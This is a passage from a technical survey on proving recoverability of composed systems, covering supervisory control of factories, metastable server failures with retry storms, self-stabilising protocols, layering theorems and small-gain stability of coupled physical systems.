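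- **The loop property:** if one party can choose between two messages, it can't send one and then the other without a message from the other party in between. Each kind of message has its own channel, so a buyer that finds both a counter-offer and a discount waiting might read them in the wrong order. It would then follow the wrong branch and leave a message unread.

The proof shows how a pair of such protocols can always finish. From any reachable state, the two parties first read all waiting messages without sending new ones. Bera and Willemse prove that this always brings them to matching states with empty channels. The parties then follow the shortest path to the end of the customer's protocol, reading each message before sending the next. Following a path of k messages takes 2k steps.

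The conditions must also hold for the customer's reduced protocol, since leaving out messages can break the diamond property. Several customers can also interfere with each other. In one of Bera and Willemse's examples, a server works with either of two customers but can deadlock when both use it. They fix this by adding a preliminary exchange in which the server selects one customer and the others wait until that conversation ends. The system then weakly terminates with any number of customers, but the server handles only one conversation at a time.

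Bera and Willemse have added checks for these conditions to ComMA, an open-source tool that engineers at Philips and Thales use to specify interfaces. An engineer enters the server's protocol, and the tool assumes a customer that completely mirrors that protocol. If the protocol violates a condition, ComMA draws a sequence of messages that shows the problem.

The theorems cover the order of messages but not the data in them. They assume that every step in a protocol is available whenever the protocol reaches it. A buyer that never pays more than 100 euros and a seller that never accepts less than 120 could follow a protocol that passes all the checks and still exchange offers forever.

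## Factories and infrastructure designed so that local checks suffice

Designers of portnets decide how two services will communicate before anyone builds either one, so checking each side separately is enough. Control engineers have applied the same idea to factories, tunnels and waterway locks. They restrict how the components of a plant may interact, and prove that any plant within these restrictions can recover if each component passes its own checks. One set of restrictions covers how components exchange messages, and another covers how engineers may write safety rules.

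### Requests and answers

In hierarchical interface-based supervisory control, a high level coordinates the plant and low levels carry out the tasks. Leduc, Brandin and colleagues (2005) treat the case of a single low level in *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control*, and Leduc, Lawford and Wonham (2005) extend it to any number of low levels in the second part of the same work. Low levels share no events with each other, and each communicates with the high level through its own interface.

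The interface is a small component whose only events are requests from the high level and answers from the low level. An assembly station, for example, might receive the request "process pallet" and answer "done", "error" or "broken down". After "broken down", its interface allows only the request "repair".

The method requires six conditions, which together make the system "interface consistent":

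1. The high level and a low level share only requests and answers.
2. In each interface, requests and answers alternate, beginning with a request. The interface is in a goal state at the start and after every answer, but not while a request is outstanding.
3. The high level accepts any answer that an interface currently allows.
4. Each low level accepts any request that its interface currently allows.
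5. Immediately after a request, the low level can reach every answer that the interface allows, using only its private events.
6. Whenever the interface is in a goal state, the low level can reach a goal state of its own, again using only private events.

The system must also be "level-wise nonblocking", meaning that the high level is recoverable when combined with all the interfaces, and each low level is recoverable when combined with its own interface. By the theorem, a system with all these properties is recoverable as a whole. Engineers can check each condition using only one level and its interfaces, without building the full model.

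The proof constructs a way back from any reachable state:

1. Any low level with an outstanding request finishes it. The low level can still reach some answer, because it is recoverable with its interface, and the high level has to accept that answer. The low level then reaches a goal state by itself.
2. The high level, combined with the interfaces, has a path to its goal. This path serves as a plan made up of private high-level events, requests and answers.
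3. The low levels fill in the missing steps. Each accepts the requests in the plan and can produce the particular answers that the plan needs.
4. After the last answer, each low level again reaches a goal state by itself.

A low level can be sure of reaching every answer only right after a request, so the plan has to start with no requests outstanding. Once a robot has made an error, for instance, "done" may no longer be reachable. The plan can also fail during a run if the station breaks down at a step where the plan needs "done". The same construction then gives a new plan from the new state.

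### Two machines that share a buffer

Suppose machine 1 makes parts and puts them in a buffer that holds one part, and machine 2 takes them out and polishes them. Each machine is a low level. The high level contains the buffer and a coordinator, which can send the requests "make" and "polish". Machine 1 sends the answer "delivered" as it puts a part in the buffer, and machine 2 sends the answer "polished". The goal is to have the buffer empty and both machines idle.

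In the first design, the coordinator requests a new part whenever the buffer is empty and machine 1 is idle. The buffer then stays empty until the part arrives, so the high level can always accept "delivered". The other conditions hold too, and the system is recoverable.

Now suppose machine 2 sometimes botches a part and has to put it back in the buffer for another attempt, with the answer "returned". Machine 1 may fill the buffer while machine 2 is polishing. If machine 2 then botches its part, the system is stuck, because there is nowhere to put the part and no other machine can empty the buffer.

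Checking that each level is recoverable doesn't reveal this. Machine 2 and its interface can always reach "returned". When the buffer is full and machine 2 is busy, the high level can still reach the goal if machine 2 answers "polished". The design fails only the condition that the high level must accept any answer an interface allows, because the high level can't accept "returned" while the buffer is full.

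One repair is to request a new part only when machine 2 is also idle. The buffer is then always empty while machine 2 works, and the design meets every condition. But the machines can no longer work at the same time.

A different interface avoids this loss. The coordinator could first send machine 1 the request "make", which it answers with "ready", and later the request "deliver", which it answers with "delivered". Machine 1 can then make the next part while machine 2 is polishing, and hold that part until machine 2 is idle and the buffer is empty. Since the interface is in a goal state after "ready", holding a finished part has to count as a goal state for machine 1. The high level's goal can still require that every part has left.

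The conditions also reject some designs that work. Suppose machine 2 never botches a part, and the coordinator requests new parts even when the buffer is full. Machine 1 holds each finished part until there is room, so the system can always recover. But the design fails the conditions because the high level can't accept "delivered" as soon as the interface allows it. Leduc and colleagues acknowledge that the method can wrongly reject systems, but they consider this acceptable because it lets them check each level independently.

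### The AIP as a hierarchy

Leduc and colleagues tested the method on the AIP, a manufacturing system that later served as a benchmark for simplification programs. Transport units move pallets between a central conveyor loop and four outer loops, three of which each have an assembly station. Station 3 also repairs damaged pallets and takes over from the other two stations when they break down. In the model, one high level coordinates seven low levels, which are the three stations and the four transport units.

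The model has 181 components and an estimated 2.9 × 10²¹ joint states in the worst case, calculated by multiplying the sizes of the levels. The program verified the system in 25 minutes using 760 megabytes of memory, while a direct check of the full model quickly ran out of memory.

The method saves work by combining the high level with the interfaces instead of the low levels. If each of n low levels has up to L states, including them all can multiply the size of the high level by Lⁿ. Interfaces with up to I states each can multiply it by only Iⁿ, so the saving depends on interfaces being much smaller than the components behind them. In the AIP, the seven interfaces could have made the high level 8,192 times larger, but they only doubled it. Station 1 shrank from 1,795 states to 120 when combined with its interface, presumably because the interface rules out requests at the wrong moments.

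In the worst case, the high level still grows exponentially with the number of low levels. Hill, Cury and colleagues address this in *Modular Requirements for Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control with Multiple Levels* by allowing more than two levels, so that designers can divide the system into smaller modules. Leduc, Dai and Song developed a method to compute the controllers for each level, whereas the original AIP controllers were designed by hand and revised until they passed. With binary decision diagrams, they could handle single levels of up to 10¹⁵ states in less than 160 megabytes. Their example was an extended AIP with around 10³⁰ joint states in the worst case.

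*Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control of a Flexible Manufacturing System* (Leduc, Lawford and Dai, 2006) describes in detail the design work needed to fit a plant into this structure. For example, transport unit 3's behavior must depend on which stations have broken down, but the unit shares no events with them. The high level therefore has four versions of the same request, one for each combination of working and broken stations.

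An older model posed another difficulty because it used one component to record both a pallet's arrival at station 3's gate and its departure. The high level needs information about the arrival and the station needs information about the departure, but no component may belong to both levels. The designers solved this by allowing the request "process pallet" only after the arrival, and the departure only after the request.

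In return, each component gets its own verdict, which the simplification programs don't provide. If a supplier changes a station but keeps its interface, only that station needs a new check. Leduc and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could sell a machine and its interface as a verified package, so the customer would only have to design a high level to operate it.

Some components don't fit a pattern of alternating requests and answers. Malik and Leduc, in *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control Using the Conflict Preorder*, give the example of an interface for the whole AIP, which can take in up to six pallets before it ejects one. They replace the conditions on requests and answers with a one-way version of conflict equivalence, which requires that any surroundings that can always recover with the interface can also recover with the component behind it.

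This allows every component to have a suitable interface, whichever events are shared. But the known algorithms for checking the condition take exponential time, and when requests and answers are easy to identify, the interfaces may be larger than those of the original method. Neither set of conditions implies the other.

### Safety rules that cannot cause blocking

Control engineers often use a program to compute a supervisor, a component that enforces the safety rules and keeps the plant recoverable while forbidding as little as possible. A supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a change in a sensor's reading. The computation, called synthesis, can take a long time or run out of memory. Yet *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020)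 starts from the observation that for several real systems, including a waterway lock and a production line, the supervisor forbade nothing that the safety rules didn't already forbid.

Goorden and colleagues list properties under which this is always the case. Earlier, in 2019, Goorden and Fabian proved the result for the strict version, shown here.

| Property | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The plant's components share no events. | One component directly blocking another |
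| Each component can get from any of its states to any other, and has a goal state. | Traps, such as the drill's stripped gears |
| Every rule has the form "event needs condition", and the event is controllable. | A rule that forbids a sensor to change |
| Each event has at most one rule. | Separate rules that contradict each other, such as "start needs gate open" and "start needs gate closed" |
| A condition is a list of alternatives. Each alternative mentions a component at most once, and none requires a component with only one state to be in a different one. | Conditions that can never hold, such as "gate open and gate closed" |
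| Conditions refer only to sensors. | Machines that wait for each other |

A sensor in these models has only uncontrollable events, so no rule restricts it, and it can change from any reading to any other while everything else stays the same. Every condition can therefore become true, which allows the event it restricts to occur. Each component can then follow its own path to a goal state, waiting where necessary for the sensors to change.

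The requirement that conditions refer only to sensors is too strict for many plants, because rules often refer to timers or other machines. Goorden and colleagues therefore drop it and draw a dependency graph instead, with an arrow from each component to every component that its rules mention. If the graph has no cycles and no component's rules mention that component itself, the plant is still recoverable without synthesis. This works because components with no outgoing arrows can reach all their states, so components that depend only on them can too, and so on through the graph. Having the robots at the bench take tools in a common order prevents circular waiting in a similar way.

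A plant can still be recoverable if its dependency graph has a cycle. Suppose a hydraulic arm has one actuator to extend it and another to retract it, and each may be switched on only when the other is off. The two depend on each other, but either can always be switched off, so the arm is recoverable. If each actuator could instead be switched off only when the other is off, the graph would be the same, but the arm would be stuck once both were on.

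For a graph with cycles, engineers need synthesis only for the components in the cycles and those that depend on them, directly or indirectly. They must first merge groups that share a component. Otherwise, if a shared component has only two ways out of some state, one group's supervisor might forbid the first and the other group's supervisor the second, leaving the component stuck. Once these groups are merged, the separately computed supervisors and the original rules always form a recoverable system.

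Goorden and colleagues first applied the method to a training version of a production line, with 28 actuators and 59 sensors. One workstation satisfied the strict properties, and another had a dependency graph without cycles. The complete line had five separate groups that needed synthesis, the largest with 512 joint states. Synthesis took less than a second for each group, compared with 370 seconds for the full line, which has 5.9 × 10²⁶ joint states. It added no restrictions in either case.

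The second case was a road tunnel near Rotterdam, modeled with 492 components, 1,668 rules and 1.87 × 10²²⁶ joint states. The groups overlapped and merged into one, with 157 components and 1,312 rules. This group still had about 10⁸⁷ joint states, but an ordinary synthesis program solved it in 19.4 seconds. On the full model, a program that simplifies components before combining them ran out of memory. Another program computed separate supervisors in 220 seconds, but the checks for whether they could block each other ran out of memory.

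### When a sensor depends on a machine

The shared buffer example shows that the assumption about sensors matters a great deal. If an engineer models the buffer as a sensor that reads Empty or Full, the rules for the first design are that machine 1 can start only when the sensor reads Empty and machine 2 only when it reads Full. These rules satisfy even the strict properties, and the design is indeed recoverable.

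For the design with botched parts, the engineer adds the rule "return part needs Empty". The model still has all the properties the theorem requires, so it is recoverable. But the real machines can get stuck when the buffer is full and machine 2 is holding a botched part. Machine 2 can't return the part until the buffer is empty, and only machine 2 can empty the buffer, which it can't do while holding the part. This deadlock doesn't occur in the model because the sensor there can change from Full to Empty at any time.

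The theorem is correct, but the model leaves out a coupling. Goorden and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that a supervisor proven free of deadlock in a model without physical interactions may deadlock on the real system. The engineer can fix this by giving the machines and the buffer shared events, but must then merge all three into one component, because the first property forbids shared events between components.

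The rules of this merged component refer to its own states, so the theorem for graphs without cycles no longer applies, even to the design that never botches a part. Synthesis is easy here because there are only 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of states. For the design with botched parts, synthesis produces the rule that machine 1 may not start while machine 2 is busy. But in a plant where most sensors respond to most machines, merging could produce a single component almost as large as the whole system.

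Both methods therefore work best when engineers can choose how the parts interact. Some engineered systems are hard to fit into Goorden and colleagues' framework, including one of their own examples, a controller that moves wafers through a lithography machine. Surroundings that nobody designed are even harder to fit. Drivers in a tunnel don't wait for a request before they act, and a fire may destroy equipment that no event in the model can restore. If an engineer models a smoke detector as an independent sensor, the proof assumes its reading will return to "clear" whether or not anyone puts out the fire. An engineer can often make such an assumption true in a factory by changing the design, but it must already be true of a tunnel fire.

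## Server systems that stay overloaded, and recovery in layers

A web service with working machines and spare capacity can still fail for hours because of a spike in demand that lasted seconds. Its parts affect each other through load, and their interfaces rarely document this coupling. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern metastable failure, in which a temporary shock leaves a system degraded after the shock has ended. Brooker (2021) objected that the pattern is less new than they suggest, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew it well.

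In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for more examples. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a count of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service to such failures. Repeated requests helped sustain more than half of the incidents.

### How a two-second spike becomes permanent

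Suppose a server answers 100 requests a second, in the order they arrive. Its queue holds up to 1,000 requests, and the server discards any that arrive when the queue is full. Users make 80 new requests a second. The program that sends a request, known as the client, waits one second for an answer. If none comes, it sends the request again, and after another second without an answer it tries a third time. It gives up three seconds after the first attempt.

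Now demand jumps to 200 new requests a second. If the jump lasts half a second, 50 requests pile up. They wait at most half a second, so no client sends a copy, and the server clears the queue in 2.5 seconds with its spare capacity of 20 requests a second. If the jump lasts two seconds, the outcome is different:

1. The queue reaches 200 requests, which take two seconds to answer.
2. Demand falls back to 80, but clients now send a second copy of every request, and soon a third.
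3. The load settles at 3 × 80 = 240 requests a second, which fills the queue and keeps it full.
4. A full queue takes ten seconds to answer, so every answer arrives after the client has given up. The server works at full speed without helping anyone.

Without duplicate requests from clients, the server would recover, since at 80 requests a second it could clear a full queue in 50 seconds. Clients send duplicates only when answers are late, but the full queue delays answers and the duplicates keep it full, so the system as a whole does not recover. This circularity is similar to that of the components whose guarantees depend on each other.

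The failure continues even after demand returns to normal. While every request times out, the load is three times the rate of new requests, so the queue shrinks only if demand stays below about 33 requests a second. Between 33 and 100, the system can be fast or overloaded, depending on its history. Preventing the failure through capacity alone would require a server that handles 240 requests a second to serve a demand of 80. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko argues that running a system in this vulnerable condition is acceptable because the alternative wastes so many resources, provided that engineers understand the workload and protect the vulnerable components.

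Shortening the queue is a simpler remedy. If the queue holds at most 100 requests, the server answers every request it accepts within a second, before the client sends another copy, so none of its work is wasted. It can finish 100 requests a second while users make only 80, so the overload ends. Checking this only requires comparing the server's longest wait with the client's timeout. The drawback is that the server turns away more requests during a spike.

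### A path back that almost never happens

Whether the overloaded states are stuck in the strict sense depends on the model. If demand is fixed at 80 requests a second and nobody can intervene, no path leads back to normal operation. If demand can vary, users might send nothing for long enough to let the queue empty, so AG EF holds.

The distance rule even certifies this version. The server's number can be the length of its queue, and the clients' number can always be 0. The server can lower the sum by answering a request whenever the queue isn't empty. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't account for new requests arriving faster than the server answers old ones.

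A long enough lull is very unlikely to happen by chance. Bringing a full queue down to 100 requests takes at least nine seconds with no new requests. If users act independently and make 80 requests a second on average, the probability that none arrives in nine seconds is e to the power −720, or less than 1 in 10³¹². A fall in demand at night is more likely to help, but it may be hours away.

An operator can also restart the server, which empties the queue. But the clients are still sending copies, so 240 requests arrive in the first second. The server answers 100 of them, and the wait is soon above one second again. The operator has to readmit clients gradually, for example by starting with 40% of them, which send at most 96 requests a second. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that, according to incident reports, only drastic measures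 such as restarting the system or disabling communication stop a failure in progress.

### Predicting how long recovery takes

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long recovery takes, not just whether it is possible. In its main example, a server can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5 new ones. Clients time out after 9 seconds and retry up to three times. In a simulated run, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. The queue was still full 600 seconds after demand returned to normal.

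The model is a continuous-time Markov chain. The system stays in each state for a random time and then jumps to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A state consists of u, the number of requests at the server, and v, the number of requests waiting to be retried. The function r(u) is the probability that a request will time out if it arrives when u requests are already at the server.

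| Event | Change | Average rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| A new request arrives and will get an answer in time | u + 1 | λ(1 − r(u)) |
| A new request arrives and will time out | u + 1, v + 1 | λr(u) |
| The server finishes a request | u − 1 | μ |
| A client retries and will get an answer in time | u + 1, v − 1 | αv(1 − r(u))/τ |
| A client retries and will time out again | u + 1 | αvr(u)/τ |
| A client gives up | v − 1 | (1 − α)v/τ |

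Here λ = 9.5 is the rate of new requests, μ = 10 is the server's speed, and τ = 9 is the timeout. With three retries, α = 3/4.

At these rates, the queue starts to grow once about one request in fifteen times out. When as many requests join the group waiting for a retry as leave it, new requests and retries together arrive at a rate of λ/(1 − αr(u)), which reaches the server's limit of 10 when r(u) = 1/15. Under Alvaro and colleagues' formula for r(u), this happens with about 75 requests at the server. Their computed recovery times also begin to rise sharply at a queue length of about 75, although they read other rough values, 65 and 100, from their plots. Without retries, the server would shorten a full queue of 100 by 0.5 requests a second and clear it in about 200 seconds.

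Alvaro and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that a full queue in this model empties with probability 1. The system is therefore certain to recover eventually, and the important question is how long it takes.

#### Escape probabilities and eigenvalues

To define metastability, they use the escape probability of a state, which is the chance that the system reaches a given set of other states before it returns to the first one. Let D contain two states, Low (no requests) and High (a full queue and many retries waiting). The system is metastable with respect to D if two things are true:

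- From Low or High, the system almost always returns to the same state before it reaches the other.
- From any state outside D, it is far more likely to reach Low or High before returning.

The formal test divides the largest probability of escaping from one state in D to another by the smallest probability of escaping into D from a state outside it, then multiplies by the number of states. The result must be much less than 1. An ordinary stable queue fails this test because it easily gets from High to Low, and a hopelessly overloaded queue fails because it easily gets from Low to High.

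The definition is connected to the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates, which determine how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. A system with only two states shows how. Suppose it goes from High to Low once in 100 hours on average, and from Low to High once in 10,000 hours. The matrix is

Q = [ −0.0001  0.0001 ; 0.01  −0.01 ],

with Low in the first row and High in the second. The eigenvalues of −Q are 0 and 0.0101. The effect of the starting state shrinks in proportion to e to the power −0.0101t, so it takes about 1/0.0101 = 99 hours to fade substantially, roughly the average time to leave High.

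Alvaro and colleagues prove a general version. If a system has k metastable states, −Q has k eigenvalues at or near 0, and each nonzero one is approximately the reciprocal of an average time to get from one metastable state to others. A program can therefore estimate recovery times from a few eigenvalues. This helps because computing those times directly becomes numerically unreliable for metastable systems.

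#### Results of the tests

The main example was metastable for queue lengths above 90, the number of requests the server can answer within the timeout. With the other values unchanged, it was metastable for demand between 9 and 10.5 requests a second, server speeds between 9.5 and 10.5, and timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds. With a faster server, only Low was a lasting condition, and with a slower one, only High was.

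Cutting demand from 9.5 to 8 was enough for quick recovery, both in the model and in a simulated run. This is a much smaller cut than in the example with 80 requests a second, partly because the model allows at most 20 requests to wait for a retry, and these add fewer than 2 requests a second.

In a second test, based on an industrial service, one server forwarded requests to another. Requests arrived at 0.5 per second, and the second server could handle 2.8. The system's mixing time, which measures how long the starting state matters, was about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, even though a plot of the most likely changes made the system look stable.

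The model needs to be tuned to each system. With the nominal values, its predictions differed from those of a detailed simulation, and the best fit used a timeout of 10.54 seconds instead of 9. The tuned model matched the simulation closely but may still differ from a running service. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines such models with simulators and programs that emulate services.

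The method doesn't check components separately either. The two-server model has about 4 million joint states, so its matrix has 16 trillion entries, and the program has to avoid storing them. Alvaro and colleagues report that models of three servers or fewer were enough to reproduce many of the problems they saw in industry.

### Components that disturb each other in a cycle

Farahbakhsh and colleagues look for the cause of metastable failures in the connections between components. They give each component a potential, a number that is 0 in its good states and positive in all others. The component's own actions must never raise it. For a server, the potential could be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can handle in one time step. For the clients, it could be the number of unanswered requests above a normal level.

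A component is stabilising if its potential falls to 0 and stays there as long as its surroundings behave well. Components are compatible if each stabilises once the components that affect it have stabilised. An action is destabilising if, even when the outside world behaves well, it can raise another component's potential or leave it unchanged at a positive value.

A metastable fault is a cycle of compatible components in which each has a destabilising action on the next. The server and its clients form such a cycle. The clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and answering outdated copies of requests doesn't reduce the number still unanswered.

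By the main theorem, every metastable failure requires a metastable fault, a cycle in which each component can destabilise the next. Without such a cycle, there is at least one component that no other can destabilise, so its potential falls to 0 and stays there. It then behaves well as part of the other components' surroundings, and the same argument applies to the remaining components until all have stabilised. Goorden and colleagues' proof for plants without circular dependencies follows a similar order.

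One step of the proof needs an extra condition, because the potential can be any non-negative real number and so could fall forever without reaching 0, for example by halving each time. The potentials in the case studies are counts, which can't fall forever.

Engineers can search for these faults by examining two components at a time. They need to know each component's potential and how its actions change the potentials of its neighbours, but they don't have to list the joint states. If they find no cycle, metastable failures are impossible under the theorem's assumptions. A cycle doesn't prove that the system will fail, because the order of events also matters. In one simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per step and received 30. It recovered from a mild surge, but its backlog grew without limit after a more severe one.

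#### Changing the order of events

Many faults are hard to find or remove, so Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose tolerating them through scheduling. The system should keep destabilising actions tentative, so that it can still cancel them, and delay them until stabilising actions have brought every potential to 0. An engineer proves that a design tolerates a fault by showing that, from any state a shock may cause, the total potential never rises and sometimes falls, and that no destabilising action happens once the system is stable.

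One suggested change to retries is exponential backoff, where clients wait longer after each failure. In the example with 80 requests a second, this works only if clients carry the longer wait over to their next requests. If each new request starts again with a one-second wait and then doubles it, its three copies go out after 0, 1 and 3 seconds. A full queue takes ten seconds to answer, so all three are sent before an answer arrives and the load is still 240 requests a second.

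The main case comes from a large gaming platform. A cluster manager is supposed to keep at least a minimum number of servers, called workers, active. Active workers regularly send a short message called a heartbeat. If a worker misses a heartbeat, the manager puts it to sleep and wakes an idle worker. After several workers crashed, the number of active workers kept rising and falling, even when the crashed ones were available again.

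The remaining workers were overloaded and missed heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep. Workers go to sleep immediately but take time to wake. By the time the replacements were active, there were too few of them to handle the load, and they missed heartbeats too. Lost messages and queueing delays did not contribute to this.

The new design delays each sleep command by more than the time a worker needs to wake up plus the interval between heartbeat checks. If waking takes 60 seconds and checks happen every 10, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. The proof has three steps:

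1. The active workers and those waking up always add up to at least the required minimum.
2. Every sleep command takes effect only after all the wake-up commands already under way, because their finishing times differ by at most one check interval.
3. Once enough workers are active, none misses a heartbeat, so the manager sends no more sleep commands.

The proof does not depend on why workers miss heartbeats, but it assumes that overload ends as soon as the minimum number of workers is active and that someone has measured how long waking takes. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested a model of the incident, not the platform's own software.

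In another case, a web server looks up answers in a cache, a fast temporary store, and queries a slower database when the answer isn't there. If the database takes too long, the web server drops the request and doesn't store the answer. When a crash empties the cache, every request goes to the database, all of them time out, and the cache stays empty.

The proposed fix is to exempt a few randomly chosen requests from timeouts, so that the cache always gains some answers. This removes the cycle between the web server and the cache. The paper also identifies a cycle between the web server and the database, which the fix leaves in place. The argument that the components are compatible assumes fewer requests than the database can serve, but the demonstration uses 40 client requests per step and a database that can serve 10.

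### Systems that recover from any state

Long before anyone described metastable failures, Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, asked whether machines that see only their neighbours can restore order in a whole network. He defined a system as self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever its initial state and whichever possible move happens each time. Two properties are essential:

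- **Convergence:** from any state, every run reaches a legitimate state.
- **Closure:** every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.

Self-stabilisation is stronger even than inevitable recovery, because it covers every state in the model, including those that the system's normal steps never reach. Covering those states is useful because a shock, such as corrupted memory, can put the system into one of them. The original drainage pump is recoverable but not self-stabilising, partly because nothing leads out of the Flooded state.

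One of Dijkstra's solutions is a ring of machines that take turns at some task. With three machines, each stores 0, 1 or 2. Machine 0 may act when its number equals machine 2's, and it then adds 1 to its own number, wrapping from 2 to 0. Machine 1 may act when its number differs from machine 0's, and it then copies machine 0's number. Machine 2 follows the same rule with machine 1's number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may act.

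Suppose an error leaves the numbers at 0, 2, 1, so machines 1 and 2 may both act. If machine 1 acts, the numbers become 0, 0, 1, and only machine 2 may act. If machine 2 acts, they become 0, 2, 2, and only machine 1 may act. Either way, the machines take turns from then on, without a central controller or a restart.

The result can depend on what counts as a single step. *Self-stabilization of dynamic systems assuming only read/write atomicity* (Dolev, Israeli and Moran, 1993) describes two processors with one bit each. One may flip its own bit when the two bits are equal, and the other may flip its own when they differ. Exactly one processor may act in every state if it can read the other's bit and change its own in a single step. When reading and writing are separate steps, a processor can act on an outdated reading, and the paper shows an endless run in which both repeatedly have permission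 to act at the same time.

### Recovery in layers

Two self-stabilising components don't always form a self-stabilising system, as the metastable failures show, but they do if one can recover without the other's help. Dolev and colleagues combine protocols in this way and call the technique fair protocol combination, where a run is fair if every component keeps taking steps.

**Layering theorem.** Suppose a system has a lower and an upper layer, and that in every fair run:

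1. the lower layer reaches a good state and stays in good states, whatever state either layer starts in and whatever the upper layer does;
2. if the lower layer is in good states throughout, the upper layer also reaches good states and stays there, whatever state it starts in.

Then, from any joint state, every fair run reaches a point after which both layers are always in good states.

To prove this, we take any fair run. By the first premise, there is a time t₁ after which the lower layer is always in good states. The rest of the run is also fair, because removing a finite beginning doesn't stop any component from taking further steps. At t₁ the upper layer may be in a bad state, since it may have acted on wrong information until then. But the second premise covers every starting state, so there is a later time t₂ after which the upper layer is always in good states. The lower layer is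 still in good states then, so both layers are always in good states after t₂.

If, in a run of the whole system, the lower layer recovers within T₁ steps and the upper layer recovers within T₂ steps after that, the whole system recovers within T₁ + T₂ steps. The same argument works for any number of layers, provided each depends only on those below it. An engineer can check the layers one at a time, and needs to know only which states of the lower layer the upper one relies on.

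A similar argument works for recoverability. The whole system can always recover if the lower layer can reach a good state from every joint state, and the upper layer can then reach a good state while the lower layer stays in its good states. Following the first path and then the second brings both layers to a good state.

#### A tree and a count

Dolev and colleagues use the technique to run a turn-taking protocol on top of one that builds a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all computers in a network without forming a loop. A simpler upper layer that counts the computers shows how the layers interact.

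Four computers form a square. The root R is linked to A and B, and both are linked to C. Each computer stores its distance from R. In every round, R sets its distance to 0, and each other computer chooses the neighbour with the smallest stored distance as its parent and sets its own distance to one more than that. Ties go to the neighbour that comes first in the alphabet. Suppose an error has set R's stored distance to 3 and the others to 0, and that all four computers update at once.

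| | R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances after the error | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 (parent C) | 1 (parent C) | 1 (parent A) |
| After round 2 | 0 | 1 (parent R) | 1 (parent R) | 2 (parent A) |

After round 1, A and C are each other's parent, so the links don't form a tree. After round 2, they do. In a network of any size, after k rounds, each computer at a distance less than k from the root stores its correct distance, and the others store at least k. The distances are therefore all correct eventually and don't change again. A last update then fixes any parents that are still wrong.

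In the upper layer, each computer sets its count to 1 plus the counts of the computers that have it as their parent. While A and C are each other's parent, each adds the other's count to its own, so both counts keep growing. Once the tree is correct, C has no children and sets its count to 1. A then gets 2, B gets 1, and R gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. These values don't depend on how wrong the earlier counts were, so the second premise holds. The first premise holds because the distances never depend on the counts.

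#### When the lower layer listens to the upper one

Suppose C sends traffic through its parent, and an engineer makes C choose whichever of A and B is less busy as that parent. If C chooses A, A becomes busier, so C switches to B. B then becomes busier, and C switches back. Each layer would settle if the other stayed fixed, but together they can alternate forever. The theorem no longer applies because the lower layer's behaviour now depends on the upper layer. Feedback between continuous systems can prevent recovery in a similar way.

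A feedback loop doesn't always lead to failure. If A and B are equally busy without C's traffic, and C switches only when the difference between their loads is greater than the traffic it would move, C stays where it is. But an engineer has to prove this for the two layers together.

The overloaded server can avoid the loop by keeping new requests and retries in separate queues and giving the new ones priority, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest. In the example, this creates two layers. The lower layer is the queue of new requests, which receives 80 a second and can use the full capacity of 100, so it shrinks no matter how many copies the clients send. Once new requests get an answer within a second, clients stop sending copies, and the spare capacity clears the copies already queued. If each queue starts with 1,000 requests, both are empty after about 100 seconds.

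This works only if clients mark every copy as a copy. If they present copies as new requests, the lower queue again receives 240 requests a second and the loop resumes.

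## Coupled physical systems and shared actuators

Feedback between an overloaded server and its clients can keep both from recovering. Feedback can also keep physical systems from recovering, but their sound levels, temperatures and voltages change continuously rather than in steps. If each component settles on its own, control engineers can often multiply a few numbers to tell whether the whole system will settle too. Other components recover only with the help of a motor or pump. If several of them share one, recovery also depends on how they divide its power.

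### Two rooms and an open intercom

Someone leaves an intercom switched on between two rooms. Let x and y be the sound levels in the rooms, measured above the normal background. Sound fades by itself, but each loudspeaker adds sound in proportion to the level in the other room. A simple model, with time in seconds, is

x′ = −x + ay
y′ = −y + bx

where x′ and y′ are rates of change and a and b are positive numbers set by the volume controls. If either room is silent, the sound in the other halves every 0.7 seconds. Each room therefore recovers on its own.

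The eigenvalues of the matrix [ −1 a ; b −1 ] show what happens when both rooms are noisy. Solving (−1 − λ)² = ab gives λ = −1 ± √(ab). Each eigenvalue has a corresponding mix of x and y that changes in proportion to e^(λt).

| ab | Eigenvalues | What happens to a noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 and −1.5 | It fades, but eventually only half as fast as in a single room. |
| 1 | 0 and −2 | It settles at a constant level and stays there. |
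| 4 | 1 and −3 | It grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. |

So the rooms recover together exactly when ab is below 1. One volume control can be set high if the other is low enough.

Each state in this model has only one possible future, so if the system can recover from a state, it will. The sound never reaches exactly zero, so the goal has to be a small range of levels, such as anything below 0.01.

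### Gains and the small-gain theorem

To apply the test ab < 1, an engineer doesn't need to know how sound fades in each room. It is enough to know how strongly each room responds to the other. The general concept is input-to-state stability (ISS), which Capucci and Myers credit to Eduardo Sontag. A component is input-to-state stable if its distance from the target is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on where the component started and fades to zero, and the other depends only on the largest input so far. For room 1, the bound is

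x(t) ≤ x(0)e⁻ᵗ + a × (the highest level of y so far).

The factor a is the room's gain. In general, a gain can be a function rather than a constant, because a component may respond more than proportionally to large inputs.

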